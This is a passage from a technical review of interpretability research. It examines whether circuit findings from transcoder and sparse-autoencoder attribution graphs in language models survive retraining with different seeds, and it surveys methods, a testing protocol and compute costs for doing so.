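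Studies that use different dictionaries can still miss the same things. *Circuit Tracing* and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies planning with transcoder circuits, both freeze the attention patterns. If a model's plan works partly by changing where the model attends, both methods will miss that part, whatever dictionary they use.

Finding a circuit in another language model is a different test from finding it with another dictionary for the same model. Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a result about language, originally from Haiku, on Gemma 2 2B, using a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. They found separate features for Spanish and for basketball, and the model continued in English when they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values. The supernodes and the conclusion matched those from Haiku. Arora and colleagues followed their Llama 3.1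 8B experiment on capitals with one on Qwen3 32B, where they found supernodes for capitals, for particular states and for suppressing state names.

These results make it more plausible that language models in general work out the state first. But Arora and colleagues used MLP neurons in other models as nodes, so their results don't show whether a second CLT for Haiku would contain usable Texas features.

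### Coarse results that outlast individual features

The clearest evidence from retraining dictionaries with different seeds comes from *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They trained SAEs on the rows of Qwen3.5-2B's unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into logits. Each row belongs to one token, and a feature is a direction that several rows share. These SAEs are very different from transcoders, but the method of comparing dictionaries could carry over because the tokens are the same for every seed.

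He and colleagues studied 63 word pairs, such as "bug" and "insect", with three dictionaries at each of two sizes. The dictionaries of each size were trained with different seeds, which changed the starting weights, the data order and the sampling. For each word in a pair, they took the features that most favoured it and listed the tokens most closely associated with those features. They then measured how many of the tokens listed for two of the dictionaries were also listed for the third.

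| | Wider dictionary | Narrower dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens that a third dictionary recovered | 75% | 72% |
| Shared tokens that nearest neighbours recovered | 49% | 43% |
| Jaccard index of the full token groups | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Decoder cosine of matched features | 0.31–0.34 | 0.52–0.55 |

The nearest-neighbour method uses similar rows of the matrix directly, without a dictionary. The SAEs recovered clearly more than this method did, so they learned something reproducible beyond which tokens have similar rows. Token groups for unrelated word pairs recovered only 1% to 2%.

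The 72% to 75% figure applies only to tokens that two runs already agreed on, which are presumably the easy ones. The full groups varied much more. If two groups had 100 tokens each, a Jaccard index of 0.21 would mean they shared about 35. Each group seems to have a reproducible core and a larger remainder that depends on the run.

He et al. also looked at the top 12 tokens of individual features. Up to three features from another run together recovered a median of 83% to 90% of these tokens, compared with 25% by chance. So the content of one feature was often present in another dictionary, but spread over several features.

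The training recipe may matter more than the seed. An older dictionary with different preprocessing recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer runs found. The reference set is slightly different, so this figure isn't exactly comparable with the 72% to 75%, but the gap suggests that some disagreements between public dictionaries would disappear if they differed only in seed.

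Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, make a broader claim on weaker evidence. They trained SAEs on small neural networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had a mean decoder cosine of about 0.35, and only 1% to 2% exceeded 0.7. Patil and colleagues nevertheless describe the features' causal effects as stable. Removing a feature changed the network's solution mainly in a small part of space and time, and they measured this localisation as the fraction of the domain containing 80% of the effect.

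However, they report stability across seeds of the physics network, not of the SAE. They take the features for this test from the first of three SAEs, so the test does not show whether another SAE seed would give the same localisation. They state that the standard deviation across network seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite shows spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may also include differences between physical concepts.

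The localisation also follows largely from how the SAE works. Patil and colleagues remove a feature just before the network's final linear layer, so the change in the output is

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\, W_{out} d_k.$$

Here $z_k$ is the feature's activation at position $x$ and time $t$, and $d_k$ is its decoder direction. Since $W_{out} d_k$ is the same everywhere, the size of the effect at each point is proportional to the activation. Any SAE whose features are active only in small regions will therefore give localised effects. An attribution graph has more layers between a feature and the output, so this kind of stability is little help in predicting whether a circuit will recur.

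### What interventions validate

Researchers usually intervene on the original model to answer the objection that a circuit exists only in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such interventions generally agreed with their graphs in direction, with some deviations. These tests depend on the dictionary for some purposes but not others.

A researcher changes a set of features by adding a vector to the original model's activations. This vector is the sum, over the features, of each feature's change in activation times its decoder direction. Someone else could save the vector and reproduce the switch from Austin to Sacramento without loading the transcoder, so the vector's effect is a fact about the model. The dictionary is still the only basis for labelling the vector "California" and for saying that the model normally uses it.

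Suppose that direction $c$ represents California in the model and that a perpendicular direction $s$ raises the Sacramento logit directly. The California feature writes $c$ in seed A and $0.8c + 0.6s$ in seed B. If the model uses the state to find its capital, both seeds' features can produce "Sacramento". If the model does not use $c$, only seed B's feature can, and a researcher with only seed B's dictionary would wrongly conclude that the model uses a state step. Repeating the swap with vectors from several seeds would help expose this mistake, unless every seed mixes the two directions in the same way.

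The strength of an intervention matters for a similar reason. Multiplying activations by −4 and 10 pushes the model well outside its normal range, where a vector may have effects that it doesn't have in ordinary use. Patel and colleagues made milder changes, setting activations to zero and to twice their usual value. These changes are better evidence that Gemma normally relies on the intermediate concept, while the swap is better evidence that the concept determines which capital the model names.

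Effects on other features are harder to interpret than effects on the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used constrained patching, which holds activations fixed at their perturbed values up to a chosen layer. This prevents indirect effects before that layer, so any changes in features there match the graph's direct edges by construction. Changes in later features do test the graph. They can differ from its predictions because the graph lacks a mechanism that outweighs the predicted effect, or because an indirect path in the graph doesn't exist in the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important validation.

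A researcher could also test two seeds together by adding seed A's California vector to the original model and checking whether seed B's California features become more active in later layers. This would connect the two supernodes through the model's computation instead of their labels. None of the replications described here includes this test.

### How well each claim holds up

**The model uses an intermediate concept.** The Texas step is the best-supported claim in the table. It appears with both CLTs and per-layer transcoders on the same model and in nearly all of Patel and colleagues' prompts, and interventions on the original model confirm that it matters. A reseeded transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would very probably produce a Texas supernode too.

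There is much less evidence for circuit claims that don't involve simple facts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), an earlier version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, describes a stricter test of rhyme planning by Hanna and Ameisen. To pass the test, the model must predict the planned word before writing it, and that prediction must causally affect the word. Since neither condition depends on a particular feature, researchers could apply the same test to transcoders trained with each seed.

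**One concept feeds another.** Swapping Texas for California supports the claim that the state influences the answer, but not the particular edges in the graph. A CLT can combine steps that per-layer transcoders keep separate. Li's experiment with SAEs also recovered less than half of one seed's graph from another's active features. The general order of Dallas, Texas and Austin is therefore more reliable than a claim that one supernode drives another directly. In the rhyming example, steering the planned words at the line break changed the final word, while steering at other tokens had no effect. That supports the role of the line break, but the steering vectors came from a single CLT.

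**A particular feature plays a role.** Claims of this kind are the most likely to change with the seed, because many features have no match in another run and some close matches have different effects. For example, models seem to find rhymes for "bent" with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as dedicated "-ent" features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues don't know whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into several features. If the set of endings kept changing with the seed, splitting would become more likely. It is still reasonable for a paper to name a single feature if that feature closely matches an MLP neuron, since such features usually recur.

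No replication supports an exact number of features or an exact share of influence. Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph has six features in its Texas supernode, but that count depends on the dictionary's width, the pruning and who grouped the features. Shares of influence can also change with only a little extra training. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a transcoder for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The reconstruction error rose only from 22.6% to 23%, but the share of influence that came from input tokens rather than error nodes fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. A difference of two percentage points between two graphs is therefore not good evidence of a difference in mechanism. Effects on the output are safer to quote, as long as the paper also gives the vector that produced them.

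**A path's absence** from a graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The dictionary may lack the relevant features, pruning may have removed them, or the effect may run through the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect an attention effect in their acronym example, where "National" has little influence on "DAG" in the graph but may help to determine where the model attends. Training the dictionary with a different seed would not reveal that effect. In the Dallas example, inhibiting the Dallas features left the say-a-capital features mostly unchanged, which is better evidence than a missing edge. But for any say-a-capital features before the intervention layer, this result follows from the graph by construction.

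Retraining with a different seed could help most where the dictionary may have missed something. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found planned words in only half of the poems, and suggest that the CLT may lack the features or that the model may not always plan. If the model always plans and each CLT independently misses half of the cases, two CLTs together would find planned words in 75% of the poems. If the model plans in only half of the poems and the CLT misses nothing, the figure would stay at 50%. But a figure near 50% would not show which explanation is right, because two CLTs with the same training recipe could miss the same words.

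## Training and reporting methods that reduce dependence on the seed

Two dictionaries can agree because the data led both training runs to the same features, or because both runs started from nearly the same initialisation. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, use "stability" for any agreement between finished dictionaries, and "stabilisation" for runs that start far apart and move closer together during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determines the features, so it is the better test of any method for reducing seed dependence.

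### Methods that share a starting point

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which anchor features to real activations, and tested them on vision models. The method summarises the activations as cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$, and builds the decoder directions as

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centres. The matrix $\Lambda$ lets each feature move a limited distance away from its average. In the standard implementation, every feature starts at a cluster centre and every run uses the same centres, so all runs begin training with identical decoders.

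Brzozowski and Chung compared pairs of SAEs on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M to test whether the anchoring or the shared start produces the agreement. The distance in the table is one minus the mean decoder cosine of matched features, and $R^2$ is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
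| Archetypal, starts at the centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, starts at the centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts at the centres agrees better across runs than the archetypal SAE does, so the anchoring isn't needed for the agreement. It may also slow stabilisation. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starting decoders, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it reached 0.17. They used one layer of Pythia and one class of images (rabbits), and did not vary the settings, so anchoring might still help elsewhere.

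Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measure. Cosine depends on angles from the origin, so any two cluster centres look similar if all activations share a large average component. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

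A method for transcoders also uses a common starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder direction to that of a randomly chosen MLP neuron, add 10% noise and start the decoder at zero. With 256,000 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, so about a dozen features start near each neuron in any run, and two seeds should agree closely from the start of training. Because this agreement would come from the initialization, it would not be evidence that training converges on the same features, though the shared starting points are at least parts of the model itself.

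### Pooling and ensembling

Gerasimov and colleagues build a new SAE from features that recur across independent runs. They go through the features of several SAEs, keeping each one only if its decoder cosine similarity with every feature already kept is below 0.7. They then count how many of the original SAEs contain a match for each kept feature. They initialize the new SAE with the 16,384 most common features and train it for about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary run.

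On GPT-2, the pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least common features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. The pooled SAE's features had slightly better automatic explanations, scoring 0.850 instead of 0.818, but it scored lower on two tests of how well small sets of features isolate a concept.

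The source SAEs have different starting weights, so a feature that appears in many of them has stabilised despite those differences. Even four source SAEs gave a pool in which common features dominated. Most of the compute therefore goes to a few full training runs, since the final training adds only about 0.2% of one run. The final training also reverses some of the gain in reproducibility, because it moves some features towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

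Selecting common features would probably exclude rare ones, such as the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations. Attribution graphs would then have to assign the contributions of the excluded features to other features or to the error node.

Ensembling keeps the features from every run. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Gadgil, Lin and Lee to combine independently initialised SAEs by bagging, which joins the features of all runs, or by boosting, in which each new SAE learns from the errors of the earlier ones. If a researcher averages the predictions of five transcoders, every feature has a fifth of its usual decoder strength. A feature that all five learned appears five times, and a feature that only one learned appears once. The average should vary less between ensembles than a single transcoder does between seeds. But the graph could have five times as many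 active features, and the researcher would still have to group the copies.

### Joint training

Another option is to train several SAEs at once with a penalty for differences between their features. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that increases as the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in another SAE decreases. The method also restarts an SAE with new weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

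Marks and colleagues first tested the assumption behind the penalty on synthetic data with 512 known features. When they compared two ordinary SAEs, features that were more similar to their counterparts also tended to be more similar to a true feature (correlation 0.625). However, each SAE also contained 5 to 15 features that agreed across runs but resembled no true feature. These features were rarely active, and the full method removed them. On GPT-2, joint training lowered the reconstruction loss by up to 21%, although these SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens.

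Agreement between jointly trained SAEs isn't evidence of reproducibility, because the loss directly rewards it. A fair test would be to train two groups of SAEs separately and compare a dictionary from one group with a dictionary from the other.

### Sparse coding and regularised training

An SAE's encoder computes all its activations in one step, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that its errors push different runs towards different dictionaries. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector $x$, it searches for the best nonnegative feature activations $a$ under the current dictionary:

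$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}\,a - b_{dec}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j.$$

The last term keeps $a$ sparse but also makes the active features too weak, so a second step refits their strengths without that term. The method then updates the dictionary, with a penalty on pairs of features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which a shared starting point alone could not achieve. On two vision and two language models, its matched features had a mean decoder cosine similarity of 0.84 and a mean activation correlation of 0.78, which are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competing method's results. The gain in activation correlation may matter more for attribution graphs, since a feature must be active on the prompt to appear in the graph.

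Duplicate features also inflated agreement in these experiments. Without the penalty on similar features, dictionaries for the vision model CLIP had a mean decoder cosine of 0.85, but 5,564 of their 12,288 features were duplicates. With the penalty, there was about one duplicate, and the cosine fell to 0.78 even though the dictionaries were more useful.

The search makes ConSDL slow. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing activations after training took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, with 768-dimensional activation vectors.

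Training changes that need less compute can also reduce dependence on the seed. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at 1. With this constraint, TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B agreed better across seeds throughout training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 72% of features were stable in an SAE trained to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels, compared with 52% in an ordinary TopK SAE. However, it explained slightly less of the variance, 87.6% compared with 89.2%.

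### Moving the methods to transcoders

Of all these methods, only neuron initialisation comes with published results on transcoders. The others come from SAEs, and some would need substantial changes.

Pooling should carry over to transcoders if each pooled feature keeps its encoder and decoder together, and if two features count as duplicates only when both their encoder and decoder directions match. For a CLT, the decoders for every output layer would have to match, so fewer features would count as common. Joint training could compare features in the same way, but several very large CLTs would have to be held in memory at once.

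Aligned training makes less sense for a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder directions lie in different spaces.

Using sparse coding to find a transcoder's activations would require the MLP output, which the transcoder is supposed to predict. It would also leave the features without encoder directions, which the formula for the graph's edges requires. A researcher could learn the decoder by sparse coding and then train an encoder to predict the activations from the MLP's input, but the encoder's errors might bring back some of the seed dependence.

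### Whether consistency should be a goal

Song and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that mechanistic interpretability should prioritise feature consistency in SAEs because, in Brzozowski and Chung's summary, inconsistent features undermine claims about circuits. Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments give this view some support. Across methods and settings, the correlation between seed agreement and recovery of the ground truth was 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for activations. But the synthetic data were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not have that structure.

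Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a pragmatic decomposition of a model's activations, which can be useful without being the only correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a related argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that a concept occupying several dimensions can have many valid sets of features. If so, forcing every run to learn the same set would only establish a convention.

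The MLP's own neurons are a perfectly reproducible basis, because using them requires no further training and so no seed, but they miss things that transcoders find. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in its top example, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, with a trained linear correction to the output, the most active neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did.

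The disagreement matters less for circuit research than it seems. Someone who regards dictionaries as pragmatic tools can accept that two seeds split the concept of Texas into different features, but should still worry if only one seed's graph leads to the conclusion that the model uses that concept. Consistency across seeds is therefore most useful for testing a paper's claims, at whatever level the paper makes them. Training for consistency is riskier, because a loss that rewards agreement can produce agreement on the wrong features.

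### A protocol for two to five seeds

Researchers can test a circuit study's claims with a few dictionaries if they fix the claims, prompts, pruning settings, supernode rule and number of seeds in writing before training. Adding seeds until the results look good would bias the outcome.

Each new run should keep the same language model, data and settings but change both the starting weights and the data order. Published comparisons often change only one of these. Saving the initial weights and a few checkpoints helps researchers tell whether runs agree because their features stabilised during training or because they started from the same weights. For every run, the paper should report the reconstruction error, the number of active features per token, and the numbers of dead and duplicate features.

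Researchers need to match in detail only the features that the paper names or intervenes on, often a few dozen. For each feature, they look for a counterpart with similar encoder and decoder directions, check whether it is active on the prompt, and compare the effects of removing the two features. Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output when removed, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine similarity.

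The researcher should then use the same written rule to group the features in every graph. Anyone who groups the features by hand should not see the other seeds' graphs first. Finally, the researcher repeats the main intervention on the original model with each seed's supernodes, using the same strength each time instead of searching for the best one.

The results belong in a table with one column per seed. For the Dallas circuit it might look like this, with invented numbers:

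| Result | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule finds a Texas supernode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas supernode's share of feature influence | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Error nodes' share of total influence | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Probability of "Sacramento" after the swap | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Direct edge from Dallas to Austin survives pruning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seed 1's main Texas feature has a match that passes the output test | – | Yes | No |

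With these results, researchers could claim that the model uses Texas and that the swap works. They should report the Texas share as a range, say that the shortcut appeared with two of three dictionaries, and avoid basing an argument on the single feature.

A second seed mainly helps find failures, since one clear failure shows that a result depends on the dictionary. Successes are weaker evidence. If a result holds for three seeds out of three, the 95% lower confidence bound on its probability of holding for another is only 0.37, and for four out of five it is 0.34. Papers should therefore report how many seeds were tested and how many the result held for, instead of calling it reproducible.

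### What retraining costs

The table gives the compute for CLTs with published budgets. Zhuo and colleagues do not give a total, so the figure for Qwen3-8B-Base is an estimate. It is their fastest step time (0.355 seconds on 128 GPUs) times the number of steps needed for 3.2 billion tokens, assuming 8,192 tokens per step.

| CLT | Features | GPU-hours per seed | GPU-hours for four more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
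| Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues | 1.0 million | 136 | 544 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues | 2 million | 210 | 840 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues | 5 million | 3,844 | 15,376 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues | 1.2 million | about 4,900 | about 19,700 |

The estimate for Qwen is probably low, because training begins with ten times as many active features per token. The number of layers also matters, because the size of a CLT's decoder grows with the square of that number.

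All seeds can share the same stored activations, and the researcher only has to read them in a different order for each seed. The activations take up a lot of disk space, although Draye and colleagues' library compresses those for the Llama CLT from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

Narrower dictionaries save more compute. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, halving the number of features raised the unexplained variance by about 12%. A group with enough compute for only one wide CLT may do better to train two of half the width with different seeds, as long as both are wide enough to contain the features in the circuit.

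### With only one public dictionary

Researchers who can't retrain a full set of per-layer transcoders can retrain only the transcoder at the layer containing the most important supernode, using a new seed. For Gemma 2 2B, this takes about a twenty-sixth of the training. They need the original training recipe, or the new transcoder will differ in more than its seed.

Checking the result against a second graph built from the model's MLP neurons takes even less compute, because it requires no training. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the most active neurons, again split by sign. If the neuron graph contains the same supernodes and the same intervention works with them, the conclusion does not depend on a transcoder's seed. Otherwise, the result is ambiguous, because the neurons may be too unspecific.

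In a TopK transcoder, a close match between a feature and a neuron suggests that the feature would recur with another seed, and statistics from one run can help predict which other features would recur, but neither replaces training with a second seed. Researchers who rely on one dictionary should disclose this and include their intervention vectors.
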